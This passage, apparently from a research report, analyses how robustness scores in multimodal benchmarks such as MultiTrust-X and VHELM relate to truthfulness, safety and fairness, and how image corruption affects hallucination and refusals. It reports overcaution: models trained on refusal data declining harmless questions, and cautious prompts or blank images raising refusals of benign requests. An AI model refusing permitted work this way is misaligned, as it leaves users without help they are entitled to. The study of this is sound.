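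*MoHoBench* (2025) also scores refusals on unanswerable questions about images, but the closest thing to a fix for this gap comes from a benchmark that doesn't degrade images at all. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, replaced the video, sound or text in a clip with material about something else, and asked people whether the remaining evidence was enough to answer. Refusing counts as correct only where the annotators judged that it wasn't. They also compare how often models and people refuse at each level of corruption:

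$$ACE=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\big|\text{Abs}_k-\text{Abs}_k^{*}\big|$$

Here $k$ is the number of replaced channels, $\text{Abs}_k$ is the model's refusal rate, and $\text{Abs}_k^{*}$ is the rate that the annotators considered right. The ten models tended to refuse too often with two channels replaced and too rarely with all three. An evaluator could use the same method for blur by asking people whether they can still read the sign at each severity and comparing their answers with the model's refusals.

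## Whether robustness scores track the other dimensions across models

In MultiTrust-X, models with higher out-of-distribution (OOD) scores tend to be more truthful and better at recognising private information in images, but no better at withholding it. Most of the positive correlations disappear when general ability is adjusted for. MultiTrust does not corrupt photographs, so these results concern stylised images, sensor images and unusually worded sentences.

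### The published correlations

The usual measure of such a link is the Pearson correlation, $r$. It is 1 if the models' scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.60 across 21 models between trustworthiness and general ability, which they measured with the broad benchmarks MME and MMBench. For the 30 models in MultiTrust-X, they report 0.69 and call the link "moderate" in one passage and "limited" in another. Either word is defensible, because at 0.69 ability accounts for about half of the variation in trustworthiness ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$).

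The rise from 0.60 to 0.69 doesn't show that the link has become stronger. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.82. The 2024 figure also appears to be a rank correlation, while the later one is a Pearson correlation.

Part of the link comes from shared questions. Three of the four tasks for inherent truthfulness, one of MultiTrust's ten sub-aspects, use questions from MME, so a model that answers MME's questions well scores higher on both measures being compared.

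Zhang and colleagues also correlated the sub-aspects with one another. In 2024 they found links between truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness, but otherwise "no significant correlation across different aspects". In MultiTrust-X they describe most of the other links as weak. They suggest that the three linked qualities all depend on recognising what is in the picture. For example, the toxicity tasks include identifying risky objects and their use, and the privacy-awareness tasks include noticing private information in an image.

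They conclude that each dimension needs its own test. That seems right, but "no significant correlation" is weak evidence that two qualities are unrelated. With 21 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, so a true correlation of 0.3 would usually be missed.

### OOD scores against the other nine sub-aspects

The MultiTrust-X leaderboard gives every model's score on every sub-aspect. The table shows how OOD robustness correlates with the other scores, calculated from all 30 rows of the leaderboard. These correlations do not come from the paper. The last column shows them adjusted for general ability, as explained below.

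| Sub-aspect | Correlation with OOD score | 95% interval | After adjustment for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent truthfulness (perception and reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.83 | – |
| Privacy awareness (recognising private content) | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Truthfulness under misleading inputs | 0.53 | 0.21 to 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.69 | −0.22 |
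| Stereotypes | 0.41 | 0.06 to 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Bias and preference | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Resistance to jailbreaking | 0.29 | −0.07 to 0.59 | −0.35 |
| Protection against privacy leakage | 0.03 | −0.33 to 0.39 | −0.54 |

The OOD score is more closely linked to the other sub-aspects than the word "weak" suggests. Seven of the nine intervals exclude zero, although those for stereotypes and for bias and preference barely do. The order also makes sense, since the strongest links are with tests that depend heavily on seeing and understanding the image, and the weakest are with jailbreaking and privacy leakage, where a model does well mainly by refusing.

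Jailbreaking and leakage scores do correlate, at 0.68. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safety training, so refusing is the right response, and most of the leakage tasks also count refusals as successes. A general readiness to refuse would raise both scores without helping a model recognise a sketch of a ship.

Of two open models built on the language model Llama 2, the one that recognises objects better refuses far fewer harmful requests. MiniGPT-4-L2 keeps Llama 2 frozen, whereas mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained it further on images. In the risk identification task, mPLUG-Owl2 recognised 91.3% of the objects and MiniGPT-4-L2 recognised 75.1%. But when harmful requests appeared as text inside an image, mPLUG-Owl2 refused only 14.5% of them, compared with 79.5% for MiniGPT-4-L2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training can improve perception while undoing the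 language model's safety training. The leaderboard scores follow the same pattern, with mPLUG-Owl2 12 points ahead on OOD robustness but 41 behind on jailbreaking and 35 behind on leakage.

### Removing general ability

If better vision helps models both recognise sketches and spot private documents, scores on the two tasks will be correlated across models even when robustness to unusual images has no direct link to privacy. A partial correlation removes the influence of such a shared cause to the extent that a third score measures it.

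The calculation fits one straight line that predicts each model's OOD score from its ability and another that predicts the other score, such as privacy leakage, from ability. It then correlates the parts of the two scores that the lines leave unexplained. The result is positive if models with better OOD scores than their ability predicts also tend to do better than predicted on leakage.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 68 on OOD inputs, about 10 points worse than its inherent truthfulness score of 72.5 predicts, and 98 on leakage, about 31 points better than predicted. These opposite deviations push the partial correlation down.

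The same result follows directly from the three ordinary correlations. With $x$ for OOD robustness, $y$ for the other sub-aspect and $z$ for ability, the formula is:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{xz}r_{yz}$ is the correlation to be expected if ability were the only connection between the two scores. For adversarial robustness, the observed correlation is 0.445 and the product is $0.666\times0.622=0.414$, so almost nothing is left:

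$$\frac{0.445-0.414}{\sqrt{(1-0.666^2)(1-0.622^2)}}\approx0.05$$

The table adjusts for ability using inherent truthfulness, because the leaderboard does not include the models' scores on MME and MMBench. This is a reasonable substitute because the truthfulness tasks overlap with MME's questions, and Zhang and colleagues also use truthfulness tasks to represent general capability when they compare ways of making a model safer.

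After the adjustment, no positive link is larger than 0.08. The link with privacy awareness, for example, falls from 0.60 to 0.08. So for most sub-aspects, the OOD score adds little to what we already know about a model's trustworthiness from how well it sees and reasons.

The negative value for leakage, −0.54, is the only one whose 95% interval excludes zero (−0.76 to −0.21). The Llama 2 comparison suggests an explanation. At a given level of ability, models that keep more of their safety training may refuse more often, which helps prevent leakage, and may have had less of the visual training that helps with unusual images. But three models (Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MiniGPT-4-L2) account for more than half of the negative association, so it may reflect these particular models more than any general trade-off.

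Adjusting for ability with the truthfulness score can remove too little or too much. If the score measures ability imprecisely, some of ability's influence remains in the adjusted figures. But truthfulness is also one of MultiTrust's five dimensions, so adjusting for it removes part of what the suite is meant to measure, including the tendency to report objects that are not in the picture. A cleaner adjustment would use ability tests that share no questions with the suite.

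### The "safetywashing" objection

The problem of a shared ability factor also affects other safety measures. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested across dozens of chat models whether scores on common safety benchmarks rise with general capabilities and training compute, and found high correlations for many benchmarks. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to. On this view, safety research should aim for "differential" progress, meaning improvements in safety out of proportion to improvements in everything else.

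By this standard, MultiTrust's OOD score looks moderately suspect, with a correlation of 0.67 with inherent truthfulness, but some of the suite's other scores look worse. Privacy awareness and toxicity correlate with inherent truthfulness at 0.86 and 0.81, although they belong to the privacy and safety dimensions. Even leakage, the sub-aspect least related to inherent truthfulness, has a correlation of 0.55.

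A robustness test is still useful when its scores correlate highly with ability, since users benefit from higher accuracy on blurred signs whatever the cause. But if a suite counts robustness as a separate quality, its overall score counts ability several times.

A low correlation does not show that a test is good either, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. A model that refused every request would score very well on most of the leakage tasks, and a test that produced random scores would be uncorrelated with everything.

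### Related models and outliers

The intervals in the table treat the 30 models as independent, although many are related. Six belong to the LLaVA family, three belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, and OpenAI and Anthropic supply two each. The 30 models come from roughly 15 distinct lines. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent models, the interval for inherent truthfulness would widen to about 0.23 to 0.88, and the interval for adversarial robustness would run from about −0.09 to 0.78, which includes zero.

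Leaving out a few models shows how much the results depend on them:

| Correlation of OOD score with | All 30 models | Without Otter | Without GPT-4V and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent truthfulness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Resistance to jailbreaking | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Protection against privacy leakage | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

The link with truthfulness remains after both changes. The weak link with jailbreaking halves when OpenAI's two models are left out, because they have the two highest OOD scores and are also very good at refusing. OpenAI presumably invested in both vision and safety training, which can produce high scores on both dimensions even though they have no technical connection.

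A few models, such as Otter at 15 points below the average, affect the correlation this much because most of the others have similar OOD robustness scores. Of the 30 models, 21 score between 70 and 79, and the standard deviation is 5.4 points, compared with 21.2 for jailbreaking. The narrow spread isn't mainly noise, because the OOD tasks together contain more than 4,600 items and sampling error is probably below one point.

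### Yes-or-no questions in VHELM

VHELM's results provide a second check, using different images and mostly different models. The *VHELM* paper notes that Unicorn, its test with sketches and uncommon photographs, ranks models differently from other tests. The paper does not report correlations between the tests, so the figures below are calculated from its table of scores. They cover the 17 models with the highest mean win rates, from GPT-4o down to the open model IDEFICS 2.

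| Test | What it measures | Correlation with Unicorn | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether the model reports absent objects | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| PAIRS | Social bias in judging people in images | 0.78 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Hateful Memes | Recognising hateful memes | 0.07 | −0.43 to 0.53 |
| Bingo | Resisting misleading questions and images | −0.09 | −0.55 to 0.41 |

Unicorn correlates with POPE at 0.80, which looks like good evidence that models that cope with unusual images also hallucinate less. General ability doesn't seem to explain this, since Unicorn correlates at only 0.47 with the exam questions of MMMU, and adjusting for MMMU lowers the correlation with POPE only to 0.77.

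A shared format is a more likely explanation. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture, much like Unicorn's question about the sketch of a ship. Under exact-match scoring, a model that tends to add explanations or favour "no" would lose marks on both tests for reasons unrelated to its vision. The correlation disappears on Bingo, which also tests for hallucination but isn't scored by exact match.

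PAIRS also uses the exact-match format. It shows a person and asks, for instance, whether they are a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the right answer is often that the image doesn't make this clear. There is little reason to expect that recognising sketches would make a model less prejudiced about people's occupations. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet got only 8% and 13% of these questions right and also did poorly on Unicorn, so these two models account for more than half of the association.

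The correlation with POPE also depends heavily on one developer's models. Without Anthropic's four models, which all score low on both tests, it falls from 0.80 to 0.07. The other models' scores may still be related, because the correlation rises to 0.69 when IDEFICS 2 is also excluded. IDEFICS 2 ties with two other models for the highest POPE score but answers only 62.9% of Unicorn's questions correctly.

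The correlation between Bingo and Unicorn also depends too heavily on one model to support a firm conclusion. It is −0.52 among the 16 proprietary models, but adding IDEFICS 2, which does badly on both tests, changes it to −0.09.

As in MultiTrust-X, the intervals are too narrow because some of the models are related. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same scores to three decimal places on POPE, PAIRS, Hateful Memes and Unicorn, and so do two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

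Hateful Memes has a different problem, which is that it barely separates good models from bad ones. Models must decide whether a meme is hateful, so guessing would get about half of the answers right if the two kinds are equally common. The best model reaches only 62.2%, and 15 of the 17 score between 54% and 63%. Such a narrow spread tends to lower a test's correlation with anything else, so the correlation of 0.07 is weak evidence on whether robust models are better at recognising hateful content.

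### Changing one part of a model

One way to test whether robustness is connected to the other dimensions is to change one component of a model, or one stage of its training, and see which scores change. This is a stronger test than comparing models from different developers, which can't show whether the dimensions are connected because the models differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues took this approach, applying eight published methods for improving trustworthiness to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows six versions of the model.

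| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Inherent truthfulness | OOD | Adversarial | Jailbreaking | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 | 74.1 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| With FARECLIP encoder | 45.6 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 45.4 | 27.5 |
| With SimCLIP encoder | 45.3 | 64.5 | 76.4 | 34.6 | 29.7 |
| Trained with VLGuard | 48.0 | 75.5 | 34.4 | 97.6 | 75.2 |
| Trained with SPA-VL | 48.1 | 73.8 | 29.6 | 91.8 | 99.3 |
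| With ETA safety check | 51.1 | 73.5 | 32.1 | 74.1 | 58.9 |

Across the 30 models, adversarial and OOD robustness scores are positively correlated (0.45), but improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Using either FARECLIP or SimCLIP, two vision encoders trained to withstand adversarial images, in LLaVA raised adversarial robustness by more than 46 points and lowered OOD robustness by about 10. The correlation may arise because better developers produce models that do better on both.

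Inherent truthfulness fell by almost 9 points with these encoders. According to Zhang and colleagues, robust encoders pass less visual detail to the language model. This fits the strong link between truthfulness and OOD robustness in the leaderboard, since both need that detail. MultiTrust-X doesn't test whether these encoders cause similar losses on corrupted photographs. The reduced detail gives some reason to expect that they would, although an encoder that ignores fine detail might cope better with noise.

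Four safety methods, by contrast, each changed the OOD score by no more than 1.5 points, though all of them raised resistance to jailbreaking. VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 safety training examples, most of them refusals, raised it by 60 points. SPA-VL, which trains the model to prefer safer answers, raised it by 54. ETA, which checks and corrects answers while the model is running, raised it by 37, and ECSO, a similar method, raised it by 22.

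These results are more convincing than the correlation of 0.29 between OOD robustness and jailbreaking, because the rest of the model stayed largely the same. A developer can make this model much safer without making it noticeably better or worse on unusual images. But all the experiments use a single base model from 2023, and the link could differ in larger models that combine vision and reasoning more closely.

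Even truthfulness and OOD robustness can move in opposite directions. VLGuard lowered inherent truthfulness by about 6 points while the OOD score rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to refusal training, which changes how a model answers in general. A model that starts to decline harmless questions would score lower on truthfulness even if it processed images as well as before.

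One of the eight methods, Visual Contrastive Decoding, uses corrupted images to try to reduce hallucination. It compares the model's predictions for a clean image and a corrupted copy. Words that remain just as likely when the image is corrupted probably come from the model's expectations, so the method makes them less likely to be chosen. It raised LLaVA's OOD score by 1.5 points but lowered inherent truthfulness by 1.4 and resistance to jailbreaking by 9. Using corruption this way doesn't measure how well the model copes with it.

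### From OOD scores to corrupted photographs

None of these correlations shows whether models that handle blur or noise well are also safer or fairer. To find out, a suite has to test the same models on corrupted images and on the other dimensions. Both REVAL and MMDT (Xu and colleagues) are designed this way.

MMDT tests corruption on only seven models, which seriously limits what it can show about correlations with other dimensions. Even a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.95. With REVAL's 26 models, a correlation of about 0.39 would be enough to exclude zero if the models were independent.

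The choice between absolute accuracy and the drop from clean accuracy also matters when comparing robustness with the other dimensions. Across MMDT's seven models, accuracy on corrupted photographs has a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on the clean versions, while the size of the drop has a correlation of only 0.27 with clean accuracy. Correlations between the absolute scores and safety or hallucination would therefore largely reflect the models' ability.

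The problem is more extreme in REVAL. Corruption changed most scores by less than a point, and the clean and corrupted scores correlate above 0.99 across the nine models listed earlier. The absolute corruption score would therefore relate to privacy or fairness almost exactly as the clean score does. The drops in score avoid this problem, but they are so small that chance could explain many of the differences between models.

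A useful test would need corruptions that clearly reduce performance, a separate measure of ability, and many unrelated models. The number of models would be the hardest requirement to meet if the true correlation were as weak as the one between OOD robustness and jailbreaking. Distinguishing an observed correlation of 0.3 from zero requires at least 44 independent models, more than any of these suites has tested.

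## What corrupting the image does to hallucination, refusal and fairness in one model

An evaluator can corrupt the images given to a single model and see which of its other behaviours change, instead of comparing many models. Researchers have done this fairly often for hallucination. The best evidence on fairness comes from face detectors, and there seems to be very little evidence on the refusal of harmful requests.

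### Black bananas and yellow guesses

A common explanation of hallucination is that a model with weak visual evidence falls back on patterns its language model learned from text. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As Gaussian noise increased, the probability of the answer "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

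Models shown noisy pictures were also more likely to invent objects, such as a dining table, that are common in the COCO photographs or often appear beside something in the picture.

Their method, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), uses this tendency to correct the model's answers. For each word, the model computes one score from the clean image $v$ and another from a noisy copy $v'$, with the same question $x$. VCD then subtracts part of the second score from the first:

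$$p_{vcd}(y)=\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,x)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid v',x)\big]$$

Here a logit is a raw score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two competing words, let $d$ be the gap between their scores on the clean image and $d'$ the gap on the noisy one. VCD changes the gap to:

$$d_{vcd}=d+\alpha(d-d')$$

Suppose the logit for "black" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "yellow" on the clean image and 1.5 lower on the noisy copy. With $\alpha=1$, the value Leng and colleagues used, "black" ends up 2.5 higher. If these were the only two words, the probability of "black" would rise from 62% to 92%.

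The subtraction could also promote nonsense words just because they score very low on the noisy image. VCD therefore discards every word whose probability on the clean image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

### What VCD changed on POPE

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on POPE, where half the questions ask about objects that are in the picture and half about objects that aren't. The absent objects are either chosen at random or, in the "adversarial" setting, chosen because they often appear alongside what the picture shows. The table gives results on COCO photographs, first without VCD and then with it. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

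| Model and setting | Accuracy (%) | Present objects found (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 6.2 → 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7 → 88.6 | 72.8 → 81.9 | 3.3 → 4.6 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 17.8 → 10.3 |
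| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but only InstructBLIP reported fewer objects that weren't in the image. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL made more of these errors, which VCD is meant to prevent. Their accuracy improved because they missed fewer objects that were there.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports how LLaVA-1.5-7B answers when it sees only the noisy image. On questions about COCO photographs, with absent objects chosen at random, noise lowered its accuracy from 87.1% to 76.7% and its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 28.2%. Since half the questions concern absent objects, these figures imply that the model missed 45% of the present objects instead of 24%, and wrongly reported 1.5% of the absent ones instead of 2.1%. On a harder set of questions, false reports fell from 23.1% to 19.8%.

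Noise made this model worse at POPE mostly by making it answer "no" more often. It did not make the model invent more objects. VCD pushes answers away from those the noisy image makes more likely, so here it pushes them towards "yes". That helps when a model answers "no" too often and does harm otherwise. On the harder set, where the model already answered "yes" to 54.0% of the questions, VCD raised this to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

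Yin and colleagues also got gains comparable to VCD's from sham methods, such as adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

They trace another part of the gain to the rule that discards unlikely words. In one example, the model is asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If it draws its answer at random from these probabilities, it will be wrong 8.8% of the time. VCD's rule sets the cutoff at 9.1%, so "yes" is discarded and the model always answers correctly. Leng and colleagues drew answers at random in both conditions but applied this rule only in the VCD condition. Yin and colleagues report that the rule alone accounts for nearly all of the gain in such comparisons, and it may explain InstructBLIP's improvement.

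In a later test in *ONLY* (2025), which proposes a rival method, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.1% to 87.0%, almost the same gain as in the original paper. But the precision and recall in *ONLY* imply that reports of absent objects fell from 18.7% to 14.2%. The accuracy gain is therefore easier to reproduce than the claim about which errors VCD removes.

### Hallucination in descriptions

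The results on POPE are compatible with the banana example. When a model can't see an object, "no" is a reasonable guess, but a question about a colour requires it to name a colour. A request for a description gives it even more opportunity to invent details. Corruption could therefore reduce false reports on POPE and increase them in descriptions.

*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) corrupts the images given to a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained to hallucinate less. Gaussian noise and masking increased hallucination on the AMBER benchmark, while rotation and cropping did the least harm. These results come from one model, whose special training may have changed how it reacts to noise.

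*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) corrupts street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with low light, motion blur or occlusion, each at three levels. For CLIP, references to absent objects increased notably under low light and motion blur. Under all conditions, descriptions also often left out pedestrians and traffic signs. Judgements about safety changed less predictably, and severe corruption sometimes reduced confident errors because the answers became vague. A suite that counts only false statements would score these vague answers as an improvement, although they are of little use to a driver.

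A model's answers can also stay the same under corruption because they draw little on the image. *Response Wide Shut?* measured the effect of corruption at several stages inside multimodal models and found that it carried over only weakly to the final answers. The paper links this to its finding that visual information generally transfers poorly to the answers.

Small models may rely more on expectations than large ones do. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tested VCD and similar methods on models with at least 7 billion parameters, and suggests that the language model's influence is probably stronger at 0.5 billion.

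Changing the pixels doesn't always increase hallucination. *Poison as Cure* (2025) computes a perturbation designed to reduce it and shows examples from eight models in which the altered image led to a better answer on POPE. Random noise removes information about the objects, whereas this perturbation steers the model towards a particular result, much as an adversarial attack does.

In all these experiments, the same amount of noise may leave an image usable for one model but not for another. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) deals with this problem by degrading each picture in steps, with a mixture of blur, noise, JPEG compression and lower resolution, until the tested model no longer recognises what the picture shows. A hallucination test could use the same procedure and record whether the model then guesses or answers that it can't tell.

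The prompt probably has a good deal of effect on whether a model answers or declines. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), models that were allowed to reject an image declined the ambiguous corrupted ones and classified the rest almost perfectly. Much of the apparent hallucination on corrupted images may come from tests that require an answer.

### Refusing harmful requests

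Admitting that a sign is unreadable is different from refusing a harmful request. Few studies seem to have tested whether ordinary blur or noise changes how models refuse harmful requests, but there is some evidence about the effect of uninformative pictures.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), who are not the MultiTrust team, found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that attaching a blank picture changed how often models refused harmless questions on sensitive topics such as privacy or self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of these questions without a picture and 63% with one. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. On everyday requests, the refusal rates of three of the four commercial models changed by no more than two percentage points.

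The kind of picture also affected refusals, although none of the pictures was related to the question. Using a black picture instead of a white one raised one model's refusal rate by 22 points, and using a larger blank picture raised another's by 16. On harmful requests, uninformative pictures made some models more cautious and others more compliant.

These were not corrupted photographs, so the results can't be carried over directly. But they suggest that darkening or resizing a photograph could change a model's refusals even if its content stays clear. They also show why an evaluator should test harmless requests at the same time, since a model that refuses more harmful requests when the picture is blurred may be refusing more of everything.

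Refusals are also a poor guide to what a model can see. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three open models ordinary questions about unaltered pictures, with or without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 32% of the questions from VQAv2 and 56% of those from POPE, compared with none before. (The paper prints these as 0.32 and 0.56 under a percentage label, but 0.13% of its 2,000 questions, another figure in the same table, would be 2.6 questions.)

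Gupta and Chakraborty then compared the model's score for the first word of its response on the clean image and on a corrupted one. The score still depended on the image when the model declined to answer, so the models were still processing the picture. They conclude that the instruction changed what the models output more than what they detected in the image. So if a suite includes a cautious system prompt, some of the refusals it records on blurred photographs would also have happened on sharp ones.

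Distortion can also make a model treat a harmless picture as unsafe. *Know What You do not Know* reports eight mistaken refusals among more than 3,700 answers, which is too few to estimate how common this is.

### Who loses most when photographs are degraded

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested whether image corruption impairs face detection more for some groups of people than for others. They applied all 75 versions of the ImageNet-C corruptions to 66,662 photographs of people from four datasets, producing nearly five million corrupted images. They then tested how well six systems located the faces, three of them commercial (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic.

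Corruption caused more errors for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and for photographs taken in dim light. These disparities were generally at least as large in the commercial systems as in the academic ones.

Dooley and colleagues treated each system's output on the clean photograph as the right answer, so their measure is a form of consistency. It separates the effect of corruption from any existing bias. A face that a system misses in both the clean and corrupted versions doesn't count against it. The study doesn't establish causes. One possibility is that noise hides facial features sooner in dim light or on dark skin, because both reduce the contrast in a face.

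With millions of images, even a small disparity can be statistically significant. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), an earlier study by the same group, gives some idea of the size of disparities in a related task, predicting a person's gender. The odds of an error were about 2.1 times as high for men as for women in one dataset but 1.1 times as high in another. In the one dataset with ratings of skin type, the odds were about 8% higher for people with darker skin.

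There seem to be no comparable tests on multimodal models, although one could be built from existing work. *FairSAM* (2025) proposes a measure of unequal losses under corruption, but for image classifiers. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tests each multimodal model on more than 100,000 pairs of a face photograph and a question. It doesn't report using corrupted photographs, but its questions work with any set of faces that has demographic labels, so an evaluator could blur the photographs.

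The quantity of interest would be the difference between two groups' losses:

$$D=(A_a-A_a^c)-(A_b-A_b^c)$$

If accuracy falls from 85% to 65% for older people and from 90% to 80% for younger people, $D$ is 20 − 10 = 10 points. The gap between the groups on blurred photographs is 15 points, but 5 of those points existed before the blur, so reporting only that gap would overstate the blur's effect.

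Some existing bias tests would be unsuitable for studying image corruption. In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models could guess the answers in two scene-based datasets, PATA and VLStereoSet, without seeing the picture, so blurring it could hardly change the results. Sasse, Chen and colleagues recommend portrait datasets such as UTKFace, one of the four that Dooley and colleagues used.

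Refusals would complicate the scoring here as well. Many *FairLens* questions ask about things nobody can tell from a face, so the right response is to abstain. A model that abstained more often on blurred faces would look fairer, even if it did so only because of the blur.

### Changing the model and keeping the images

In the MultiTrust-X mitigation experiments, Zhang and colleagues, the MultiTrust team, changed LLaVA-1.5-7B to improve one quality and measured the effect on the others. This report used the effects on OOD robustness, jailbreaking and leakage earlier to check the correlations between models. The table shows the overall score and five other sub-aspects for all eight methods.

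| Version | Overall | Misleading inputs | Toxicity | Stereotypes | Bias and preference | Privacy awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| RLAIF-V (against hallucination) | 55.4 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| VCD (against hallucination) | 45.5 | 39.8 | 57.6 | 67.7 | 28.8 | 48.2 |
| FARECLIP (robust encoder) | 50.2 | 35.3 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 28.8 | 49.9 |
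| SimCLIP (robust encoder) | 50.1 | 36.6 | 58.9 | 70.0 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| VLGuard (refusal training) | 67.4 | 38.8 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 56.8 |
| SPA-VL (safety preferences) | 66.0 | 40.3 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 72.4 | 53.8 |
| ECSO (check while running) | 50.9 | 38.4 | 62.3 | 72.6 | 29.5 | 55.5 |
| ETA (check while running) | 55.5 | 39.0 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 30.7 | 48.0 |

The robust encoders left toxicity, stereotypes and privacy awareness within about two points of the original. The overall score is the average of ten sub-aspects, so FARECLIP's gain of 46.6 points on adversarial robustness raises it by 4.7. Losses in truthfulness, OOD robustness and bias lower it by 4.2, and smaller gains elsewhere add 1.3, for a net gain of only 1.8. On jailbreaking, FARECLIP gained 8 points and SimCLIP lost 3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more robust encoder generally makes a model safer.

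Even the adversarial gain may be smaller against a determined attacker. MultiTrust computes its attacks on other encoders, and an attack computed on FARECLIP itself would probably succeed more often.

All eight methods lowered the score for misleading inputs by 8 to 13 points, which is odd because they have little in common. Zhang and colleagues also report separate results for ECSO and ETA on one of the sub-aspect's three tasks, which involves visual illusions. Both methods raised that score by about a point. If the three tasks count equally, scores on the other two would have had to fall by about 15 points each. Perhaps the original model was scored in a different run or graded differently. The same might be true of bias and preference, where VCD and FARECLIP have the same score, 28.75. Until someone checks this, an overall change of one or two points means little.

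Training against hallucination had mixed results. RLAIF-V, which trains the model on feedback from another AI, raised the basic perception score from 66.9 to 74.6, but the overall inherent truthfulness score fell from 54.1 to 50.4. Zhang and colleagues write that the hallucination methods brought no significant improvement in resisting harmful content. That is true of VCD, but by their own figures RLAIF-V raised the jailbreaking score by 19 points and the leakage score by 38.

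VCD was the only one of the eight methods that lowered the overall score. If it makes models more likely to agree, as Yin and colleagues found on POPE, it would plausibly do worse on tasks where the right response is to disagree or refuse.

### What refusal training costs

VLGuard achieved the highest overall score of the eight methods, but some of its gain comes from refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues compared it with training on 2,000 good answers from SPA-VL, which include fewer refusals. The VLGuard model declined 100% of the questions about its preferences, while the SPA-VL model declined 4%. This explains much of the VLGuard model's high score for bias and preference. But the VLGuard model also began harmless answers with "I'm sorry" and scored lower on identifying risks in pictures (67.3 against 76.8).

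Mixing general examples into the safety training data reduces the loss in reasoning performance. When the model trained only on VLGuard's safety data, its score for advanced reasoning about pictures fell from 61.3 to 50.8. Adding 5,000 general examples raised the score to 57.6, and adding 8,000 raised it to 59.1, but larger amounts helped no further. Resistance to multimodal jailbreaks stayed above 99% throughout.

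Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o insert an explanation of the risks before each of VLGuard's answers. Training on these examples instead of the direct answers raised the basic perception score from 66.1 to 70.0 and the advanced reasoning score from 50.8 to 55.0, while jailbreaking scores fell by no more than 1.3 points.

### RESA and the effect of the encoder

In Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA), Zhang and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the rewritten safety data and then replace its vision encoder with FARECLIP, a robust encoder. The overall score rises from 48.45 to 69.66, the highest of any open model they tested.

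That comparison changes the training and the encoder together, so it can't show how much either contributed. Their more detailed results separate the two steps:

| Version | Overall | Adversarial | OOD | Inherent truthfulness | Privacy awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 28.5 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 48.3 |
| Original with FARECLIP | 50.2 | 75.0 | 63.9 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
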